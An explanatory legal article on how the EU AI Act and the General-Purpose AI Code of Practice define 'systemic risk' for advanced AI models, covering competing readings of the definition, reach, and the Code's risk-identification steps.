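# Which harms count as systemic risks of general-purpose AI models under the EU Code of Practice

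## What does the EU require of the most advanced AI models, and what is the Code of Practice?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its provisions apply in stages, according to *Safer and more transparent AI* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Most of the Act concerns products and what people use them for, such as software that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the large AI models that many such products are built on, and a few of its articles put extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced models. Those companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks".

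The Act gives little detail on how they should do it. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 10 July 2025. Every company that signs the relevant part of the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other harm, such as discrimination or gender-based violence, each company uses its own procedure to decide whether the harm counts as a systemic risk.

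### Models and systems

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It does not define "AI model" on its own. In ordinary usage, the model is the trained component, and the system is what a developer builds around it by adding an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. For example, OpenAI's o3 is a model, and most people used it through the ChatGPT application, which is a system.

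A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The definition excludes unreleased models still in research or prototyping. Because "wide range" is vague, the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Some models that meet these criteria may not qualify, while others may qualify without meeting them. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

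The duties fall on the model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere in the world. A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider, because the European Commission counts it as one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that keeps its model private and sells only an application built on it has still placed the model on the market, so the rules apply. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

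### Which models carry the extra duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

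The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and open-source models in this tier get no exemption. A model can enter the tier in two ways under *Article 51* (as amended to July 2026). The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for counting as general-purpose. The second is designation by the European Commission, which can include models below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact based on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

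A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers that argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider.

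The 10^25 threshold is a crude proxy and will become less accurate over time. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the non-profit Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make the presumption quick to contest. The Commission can change the threshold and is supposed to do so when technology requires it, but it was still 10^25 in the text in force at the end of July 2026.

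### The four duties in Article 55

Providers in the upper tier owe four further things. In *Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, they must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use;
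- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Legally, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. *Article 88* of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V (Springlex's copy, 2024).

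These duties are short and abstract. Article 55 does not list the systemic risks that providers must assess or set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Code is meant to fill this gap.

### What the Code is

The Code is a voluntary document that model providers can sign. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. The European Commission says that more than 1,400 participants were involved, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups, rightsholders and member states, and that the drafters held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. Those who led the safety chapter later wrote of difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". The Code had to stay within the Act because a voluntary tool for showing compliance cannot create new legal obligations.

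The Code of Practice has three chapters, each written by a separate group. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to the basic obligations in Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models. Only the third, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk, and it is relevant only to providers with Article 55 duties. It covers models rather than systems, but signatories accept that assessing a model includes considering the software it will foreseeably be used in, because the surrounding system can change how well a safeguard works.

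A signatory to this chapter produces two main documents. The Framework is its general policy for managing systemic risks, including how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In the Model Report, the signatory describes to the AI Office the risks of one model and what it has done about them. The signatory must settle the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model.

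### What signing brings, and what happens otherwise

Signing the Code has a limited legal benefit. Article 55(2) allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following the Code does not bring this presumption, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly writes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adherence is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the Commission could still find that a company that had followed the Code had breached the Act.

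Signatories get a way of showing compliance that the authorities have already accepted. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The other benefits come from the Commission's statements about how it intends to enforce the law, not from the text of Article 55. For signatories, the Commission will focus on monitoring whether they follow the Code, and it speaks of "increased trust" in them. It also promised leniency during the first year to signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment.

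A company gets these benefits only for the chapters it signs. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. To do this, it reports its measures to the AI Office and explains why they are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their measures. Because the Code serves as a benchmark for these providers too, its choice of risks also matters to them.

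### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers in the upper tier, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

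Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models the drafters gave as examples of the upper tier in July 2025. Newer models have no such transition period.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the Act but nothing described so far. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with the fines and the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers. It does change who approves a code of practice. The AI Office and the AI Board used to do this jointly, but now the Commission makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and so has the final decision on any future version of the Code. The Omnibus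 also widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, notably those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

### Systemic risk is different from high risk

The postponement concerned "high-risk" AI systems, a category that newcomers easily confuse with systemic risk. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels, from minimal risk to "unacceptable" practices, which the Act bans. High risk is the second-highest level and includes systems that score exams, sort CVs, decide who gets a loan or assist in surgery. The main requirements for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

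Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so even a small, simple program that scores loan applicants can be high-risk. Systemic risk depends instead on what the most capable models can do, whichever products use them.

Both sets of rules can apply to one product. Suppose a recruitment company builds a CV-sorting tool on another developer's frontier model. From December 2027, the recruitment company will have to meet the high-risk duties for its tool. The developer already has to meet the Article 55 duties for its model. But Article 55 requires the developer to test for hiring bias only if that bias is a systemic risk, and hiring bias does not become a systemic risk just because CV-sorting is a high-risk use.

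Classification matters because the first two duties in Article 55, to evaluate and to assess and mitigate, apply only to systemic risks. The Code's full assessment process is limited in the same way. A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model, then analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. If a harm is excluded at the first step, the other three do not apply to it, and Article 55 does not require the provider to test for it or build safeguards against it, however serious or frequent it is.

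The European Commission describes the category a little more broadly than the Code's list does. When enforcement began, its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave the four listed risks as examples of large-scale harm that providers must address, and added "threats to fundamental rights".

Incident reporting is a partial exception, because Article 3 defines a "serious incident" without requiring that the risk was systemic. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider could therefore have to report a harm that it never had a duty to look for.

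## What makes a risk "systemic" under the AI Act?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, and lawyers disagree about how to read it. Whether a provider has to test its model for discrimination, for example, depends on the reading. Christoph Winter, the editor of a new legal commentary on the Act's general-purpose AI provisions, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

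### The definition, phrase by phrase

Four parts of the definition matter, going by the European Commission's edition of Article 3:

- "Risk" has its own definition in Article 3(2). It is the probability of harm combined with how severe the harm would be. A rare catastrophe can be a large risk, and so can a milder harm that happens all the time.
- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) ties these to the most advanced models. This is the specificity condition, and most of the argument about the definition concerns it.
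- There must be "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, which roughly means how many people and businesses use them. It can also come from negative effects on any of five things: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. "Reasonably foreseeable" effects are enough, so a provider can't wait for the harm to happen.
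- It must be possible for the harm to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that develops a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products.

A risk must meet all of these conditions to count as systemic. A severe, widespread harm to fundamental rights is not a systemic risk if it fails the specificity condition. The definition in Article 3 does not set a number of deaths, euros or users at which an impact becomes "significant" or its spread reaches "scale".

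The definition's grammar is also unclear. The sentence is supposed to define a risk, but "their reach" can't refer to the singular "a risk", so presumably the models have the reach and make the impact. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, from the Chair AI Regulation, presents a similar complaint by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who belongs to the group. He finds that "high-impact" and "significant impact" overlap, so it is unclear where the risk has to come from and how far its effects have to extend. He worries that providers could use the ambiguity to argue that a serious risk falls just outside the definition.

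The standard in Article 3(64) is also not fixed. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. Once ordinary models match the most advanced ones on a skill, that skill is no longer a high-impact capability. The risks from that skill may then stop being systemic, even if they are as large as before.

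### The examples in recital 110

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at its start, give some idea of what the legislators intended. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but a recital can't create a duty or override the wording of an article.

The longest list of examples is in *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's edition. It begins with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes or to public and economic security. The same sentence includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A second list covers risks that "international approaches" have identified:

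- deliberate misuse, and models that escape human control;
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that use tools to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy, where these threaten democratic values and human rights;
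- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, community or field of activity.

Three of the Code's four listed risks appear in the recital almost by name. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is close to the recital's entry on disinformation. The recital also includes bias and discrimination, which are not among the Code's four.

The recital can be read as supporting a narrow category, because it gives examples of harms that models "could pose", each of which still has to meet the conditions in Article 3(65). It could also support a broad one, since legislators are unlikely to choose examples that usually fail their own definition. The recital makes it hard to argue that discrimination can never be a systemic risk, but it doesn't establish that discrimination always is one.

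The recital also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". This sentence matters more for the specificity condition, and both sides of the dispute rely on it.

### The term in finance

Regulators took the word "systemic" from finance, where its meaning is narrower. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, uses the term only for disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the AI term back to this definition. The standard example is a bank run. One bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, some of them also fail, and eventually people who never dealt with the first bank can't get a loan.

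A well-known academic definition of systemic risk, by Kaufman and Scott, contrasts breakdowns of "an entire system" with breakdowns of its parts. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) use it in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* to criticise the AI Act. They argue that finance researchers study how institutions interact, whereas the Act attributes systemic risk to the capabilities of individual models.

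Under the AI Act, a harm can count as a systemic risk without any system breaking down. If a model's bad medical answers injured thousands of unconnected people, the harm could qualify even if every hospital and insurer carried on as normal, provided that it met the other conditions. The source of the harm can also differ from that in finance, where Carey (2025) writes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk refers to failures inside a network of institutions. The risks of AI models come partly from the technology itself and partly from how it interacts with society.

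The Digital Services Act (DSA) also makes very large online platforms and search engines assess a listed set of "systemic risks". According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the Court of Justice of the European Union took these to be large-scale risks to society in *Amazon v European Commission* (2025) and rejected the analogy with finance. The ruling doesn't cover the AI Act, but it makes it less likely that a company could escape that Act's duties by showing that its model wouldn't make a whole system collapse.

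### Three readings of "specific to"

The specificity condition is the hardest part of the definition, because almost every harm from frontier models (the most advanced of their time) also occurs with older models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways to read the condition.

On what can be called the category reading, a risk is systemic only if the kind of harm is unique to the most advanced models. Help with cyberattacks would not qualify, because older models already provide some.

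Under the level reading, a risk is systemic if its probability and severity, taken together, are markedly higher with the most advanced models than with others. For example, older models may give some help to a person who wants to build a biological weapon, but the risk is systemic if the most advanced models give far more.

The shared-capability reading is the loosest, because it only requires the risk to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text and generating images would count as such capabilities, so discrimination and false information could qualify as systemic risks without any comparison with older models.

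An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a harm would injure 10,000 people, whichever model was involved. It comes from a skill that both an older model and a frontier model have to some degree, and it meets the other conditions. In Case A, the yearly chance of the harm is 1 in 1,000 with the older model and 1 in 100 with the frontier model. Multiplying probability by severity gives an average of 10 injuries a year with the older model and 100 with the frontier model. In Case B, the yearly chance is 1 in 100 with either model, so the average is 100 injuries a year for both.

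| Reading | Case A: frontier model ten times riskier | Case B: equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Does not count | Does not count |
| Level | Counts | Does not count |
| Shared-capability | Counts | Counts |

The frontier model is equally dangerous in both cases. The level reading excludes its risk in Case B only because the older model is just as dangerous. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk that is roughly the same in more and less advanced models isn't systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms.

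This argument has some merit, because safeguards on a new model achieve less if anyone can do the same damage with an older one. It is weaker when most people have moved to the new model, because the harm they suffer then comes from that model, even if the old one could have caused it too.

The level reading also doesn't settle how large the difference in risk must be or which "less advanced" model to compare with. A tenfold difference is presumably enough, but the Act gives no figure, so a provider could dispute whether 20 percent is enough. The choice of model matters too. If the comparison is with last year's leading model, a risk that has stayed at 1 in 100 since then would no longer count as systemic, but it might still count if the comparison is with a model from three years ago. Hacker and colleagues call the general difficulty a "moving target problem" and add that if progress stalled,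 it would become unclear which models were the most advanced.

### Which reading fits the Act best

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails, although they would have preferred a more open definition. They argue that Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of probability and severity, which come in degrees, so it is natural to compare levels of risk. They also argue that if risks "increase" with capabilities, as stated in recital 110, less capable models must already carry some of the same risk.

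This second argument is also a strong one against the category reading, which would leave very few risks covered by the law. Older models can already help with hacking, so the category reading would exclude cyber offence. That exclusion would be hard to defend because recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks.

Hacker and colleagues argue against the shared-capability reading. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute, which they say makes sense only if those capabilities are unusual. If ordinary text generation counted, many small models would have high-impact capabilities and the 10^25 compute threshold would be pointless. They also note that the Code's own list of relevant capabilities consists of narrower skills, such as cyber offence.

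Hacker and colleagues also cite paragraphs 34 and 35 of the Commission's guidelines, which they read as assuming that high-impact capabilities are unique to the most advanced models and do not include generic generative techniques. The paragraphs don't go quite that far, and neither mentions generic generative techniques. Paragraph 34 allows a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risks because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The reason given is that systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. Paragraph 35 lists the evidence to send, such as benchmark results, the model's architecture and the tools it is likely to use.

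The inference is still good, because a provider couldn't disprove systemic risk by showing that its model was behind the frontier if the risk could come from abilities that nearly every model has. Paragraph 5 of the guidelines, which Hacker and colleagues don't cite on this point, supports the inference more directly. In it, the European Commission describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". But none of these paragraphs helps to choose between the category and level readings. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind the courts.

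The probability of harm in the example also depends on whether one measures it with or without the model's safeguards. The Commission says in its guidelines that a provider can't use existing or planned safeguards to argue that its model is outside the systemic-risk tier, because the model still poses risks that the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that a frontier model with near-perfect guardrails might not present systemic risk at all. If the Commission's reasoning also applies to individual risks, the level reading should use the probability before safeguards.

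### The negotiators against the chairs

Several of the Act's negotiators reject the idea that specificity limits which harms a provider has to assess. In March 2025, eight of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, to object to a draft of the Code that made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The eight included Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

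In their account, a model's capabilities or reach determine only whether the Act's rules cover it. The provider of a covered model must then assess every systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to all five of the interests in Article 3(65). They argued that the draft Code wrongly used the capability test to decide which risks to assess as well. They compared the Act with the DSA, under which a large enough platform must assess every listed type of risk. They also saw no need to show that each risk was significant, because they considered a covered model's risks significant by nature. On this view, both cases in the example count.

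The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter took nearly the opposite position in July 2025. In the statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition, and they used it to limit both the models and the risks covered. They had expected the duties to fall on so few providers because of this condition, and they asked the Commission to issue enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

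The wording of the Act supports the chairs' reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and Article 3 defines that term for the whole Act, so the specificity condition in the definition is also part of the duty. If the condition's only purpose had been to select models, it would have been unnecessary, because Article 51 already has a capability test for that. The comparison with the DSA doesn't help the negotiators much either, because, as Hacker and colleagues observe, the DSA lists its systemic risks and doesn't restrict them to the "most advanced" platforms. The negotiators' memory of what they agreed matters politically, but EU courts interpret a law mainly through its wording, context and purpose, and rarely rely on what its drafters later say they meant.

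But the chairs' position also has a gap. As the negotiators' letter pointed out, a model can qualify as presenting systemic risks through its reach. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the same sentence treats a model as presenting them if it has either high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Designation under Article 51 can likewise rest on a model's "impact" alone.

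Suppose the Commission designated a widely used model with mediocre capabilities. If systemic risks could come only from frontier capabilities, the provider would have a duty to assess systemic risks that its model did not have. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by treating the harms that led to the designation as systemic.

The Commission has not been consistent. Its July 2025 guidelines are closer to the chairs' view. But on a question-and-answer page, the Commission gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk, and adds that the risks can come from models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. When enforcement began in August 2026, it also mentioned threats to fundamental rights.

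For models that qualify through their capabilities, the level reading fits the text better than the negotiators' position or a strict version of the chairs' position. It doesn't rule out any type of harm in advance. Discrimination, privacy violations and sexual abuse could each count as a systemic risk, but only with evidence that the most advanced models make it markedly worse. There may be such evidence for some harms and not for others.

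Hacker and colleagues would rather change the law so that the definition of systemic risk doesn't refer to the frontier. Separate criteria, such as compute, benchmark results, release date or company size, would determine which providers have to deal with the risk. Legislators could then still exempt small companies without treating small models as harmless. Their examples of severe harm from less advanced models include fake nudes of real people made with image generators. The July 2026 amendments did not change the definition in Article 3(65).

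### Where reach fits in

The strongest case for counting widely used models as posing systemic risk comes from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It leaves out people who only come across the model's output, since counting them would include practically every internet user.

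The harm they describe is gradual. A chatbot influences what its users read and how subjects are presented to them. One slanted answer has little effect, but the same slant across millions of conversations can shift public opinion or reinforce prejudice. Their examples are a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it and one that reproduces gender stereotypes in its stories. Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases.

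Röttger and colleagues expect these harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they consider these risks "almost certainly materialising right now", whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic risks are. The harms also come more from ordinary use than from misuse, so a provider would need different methods to find and reduce them.

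The study's legal argument rests on recitals 110 and 111, Article 3(65) and the designation criteria in Annex XIII. These passages show that the Commission can take reach into account when it classifies a model, but they are less help in showing that a particular harm is systemic. In Article 3(65), reach is one way for the impact on the market to be significant, but the specificity condition refers only to capabilities. A reach criterion would also bring in more providers and could draw attention away from frontier risks, a trade-off the study doesn't try to resolve.

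Reach also complicates the level reading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model and a frontier model each give one harmful answer per million conversations. The older model has 10 million conversations a year and gives 10 harmful answers, while the frontier model has 1 billion and gives 1,000. The risk per conversation is the same, but the total risk is a hundred times higher with the frontier model. Recital 110 supports using the total, since it says risks "increase" with reach as well as with capabilities. The wording of Article 3(65) gives less support for this, because the difference comes from popularity. A provider could argue that the harm has nothing to do with what its model can do, and a regulator could reply that people use the model because it is so capable. The Act doesn't settle which of them is right.

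### "Significant impact on the Union market"

The reference to the market seems out of place in a definition that also covers fundamental rights. The Act is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to support the internal market, and much of the Act follows the pattern of product safety law. Hacker and colleagues think the phrase may come from this background.

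A narrow reading of the condition requires an economic or commercial effect. A cyberattack that shut down payment systems would easily meet it. Even large-scale discrimination might not, because it violates people's dignity and right to equal treatment but may affect trade only indirectly. False statements that ruin individual reputations might not meet it for the same reason.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading. They argue that EU law builds and regulates the Union market and that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so a serious effect on those rights is an effect on the market. They draw on scholarship, going back to Karl Polanyi, that treats markets as legal and social creations. The Act's wording gives them some support, since it refers to an impact on the market "due to" negative effects on rights, among other things. They concede that this isn't conclusive,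 because the sentence can still be read as requiring proof of a separate market impact.

Other parts of the Act also support a broad reading. Article 3 uses "Union market" for the place where companies supply their models, so an impact on it could mean an impact within the EU. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the internal market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a threshold based on users rather than revenue or economic loss. A narrow reading would also make the list of five interests rather misleading, because a violation of fundamental rights would count only if it also cost somebody money.

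This condition will probably exclude fewer harms than the specificity condition. The European Commission considers that a model above the 10^25 threshold could significantly affect the Union market through its reach or its potential negative effects. Because this view concerns the model rather than each of its risks, a provider could still claim that one particular harm has little effect on the market, but that would be hard to defend for a product with millions of European users.

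### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The last condition concerns how a harm spreads. Companies build many products on the same model, so a flaw in the model can turn up in all of them. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with systematically biased outputs, which employers use to screen applicants, banks to assess borrowers and platforms to moderate posts. The bias affects all of these uses. None of these companies can see the whole pattern, but the model's developer could have corrected it once for everyone, which is probably the best argument for placing duties on the developer.

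Hacker and colleagues contrast this vertical spread with the horizontal spread that matters under the DSA, where content passes from one user of a platform to another. The two can combine when a chatbot is built into a social network, because the model can create a harmful image and the platform can then distribute it. Their example is the sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced at scale on the social network X. They argue that assessing the model and the platform separately would miss how each adds to the other's risks.

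The value-chain condition fits some of the gravest risks less well. If one person uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the disease spreads from person to person rather than through companies that build on the model. Yet everyone involved treats biological weapons as a central case of systemic risk, so the condition can't require the injury to pass through a series of products. A more workable reading is that the dangerous capability must be available through the value chain, to many users or in many products. Article 3(65) requires only that the spread "can" happen, and recital 110 includes a single event with a chain of consequences.

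On that reading, both social harms and weapons risks easily meet the condition. A model's tendency to stereotype women carries over into every product built on it, just as its knowledge of pathogens does.

### Uncertainty as a legal category

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the definition has a more basic problem than its wording. The EU had planned to regulate AI by its uses, but ChatGPT's arrival in the middle of the legislative process disrupted that plan, and the rules on general-purpose models were added late. Legislators wanted to control these models without knowing what harm they would do. In Carey's view, "systemic risk" is a placeholder for what they didn't know. The Act turns that uncertainty into a legal category, which companies and regulators must then treat as if they could measure it.

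The uncertainty is partly scientific. Economists have studied past financial crises, but many of the harms people expect from advanced models remain speculative. Rules based on unsettled science can turn out badly. Carey gives the example of the EU's rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which aimed to let small fish escape so that stocks could recover. Scientists later questioned the premise, because removing the largest fish also removed the genes most likely to produce large fish in future.

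Carey calls the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" because it measures the most advanced models against the most advanced models. The compute threshold also reflects past models. A provider can use these rules to determine whether its model is in the upper tier today, but not which harms the legislators wanted to prevent. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote of formulas so empty that they leave every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening.

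This goes a little too far, because Recital 110 does name harms, and the Commission's guidelines now explain how a provider can contest its classification and with what evidence. Carey recognises that a fixed list would have had problems too, since ChatGPT didn't fit well into the Act's original categories. Legislators often use open terms such as "reasonable care" and leave others to work out the details. Carey also doesn't want general-purpose models to go unregulated.

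The more serious objection is that the Act leaves much of the identification of systemic risks to providers, with the Code as a guide. It does so because they know their models best, but Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests. As early evidence, he cites the drafts of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the main list to one for "potential consideration". Tests can show fairly clearly whether a model can write working malware, but it is much harder to show that a model slowly entrenches prejudice across a continent. The provider would have to pay to fix this effect, yet it also makes the first decision on whether to look for it. The Commission can challenge that decision.

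## How does the Code sort risks, and what does being listed change?

A signatory makes that first decision under Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The Code already classifies the four listed risks, which it calls "specified systemic risks", as systemic for every model the chapter covers. For any other harm, the signatory decides for itself after working through three steps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a "two-track approach", with the four specified risks as a "mandatory floor".

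A signatory must assess a specified risk even if its model is bad at the relevant skill. For example, a company whose model is weak in biology still has to assess the risk from biological weapons. It can keep the assessment shorter, since the chapter's recitals tie the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, this procedure binds only signatories because the July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" and no harmonised standard for these models exists yet.

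### Compiling a list of possible risks

The process for other harms starts with a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, Appendix 1.1 divides them into five types, one for each of the five interests in Article 3(65). It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they write the list:

- major accidents, and harm to critical sectors or infrastructure;
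- harm to public mental health;
- discrimination, loss of privacy, and restrictions on free expression and access to information;
- harm to democratic processes or economic security, and the concentration of power;
- damage to the environment and to "non-human welfare", which presumably means mainly animals;
- false, hateful, violent, radicalising or illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

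Signatories commit to considering these examples, so a company that never considered discrimination would not have followed Measure 2.1. But a signatory can consider an example and conclude that its model poses no such risk, or that the risk isn't systemic.

The signatory also has to gather evidence for the list, including research and incident records about AI models in general and whatever it knows about how people use its own model and similar ones. The suggested methods range from web searches to interviews with vulnerable groups. Signatories must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, including any warning they publish about a particular harm.

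### Analysing each risk

In the second step, the signatory analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on its list. Appendix 1.2 covers the nature of the risk, beginning with three "essential characteristics" that repeat the conditions in Article 3(65):

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, a new model finds and exploits software flaws that older models miss.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market. For example, attackers use those flaws to shut down card payments in several member states.
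- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain. For example, a model recommends dangerous doses of a medicine, and every health app built on it gives the same advice.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawyers are still unsure whether a risk must meet every requirement in the Act's definition. The Code's word "essential" suggests that it must, but the appendix is less strict about how to apply the requirements, saying only that they "inform" the identification of systemic risks.

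Appendix 1.2 then gives six "contributing characteristics":

| Characteristic | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or first appears at the frontier | A better model gives more useful help with designing a virus |
| It grows with the model's reach | A chatbot's wrong answer about the date of an election misleads more voters if more people use it |
| It can materialise faster than people can respond | Fraudsters with cloned voices empty bank accounts before banks change their checks |
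| It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction | An attack on the power grid also stops hospitals and water pumps |
| It is hard or impossible to reverse | Thousands of people copy a fake nude image, and the victim can never get all the copies deleted |
| A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One person releases a pathogen and infects a city |

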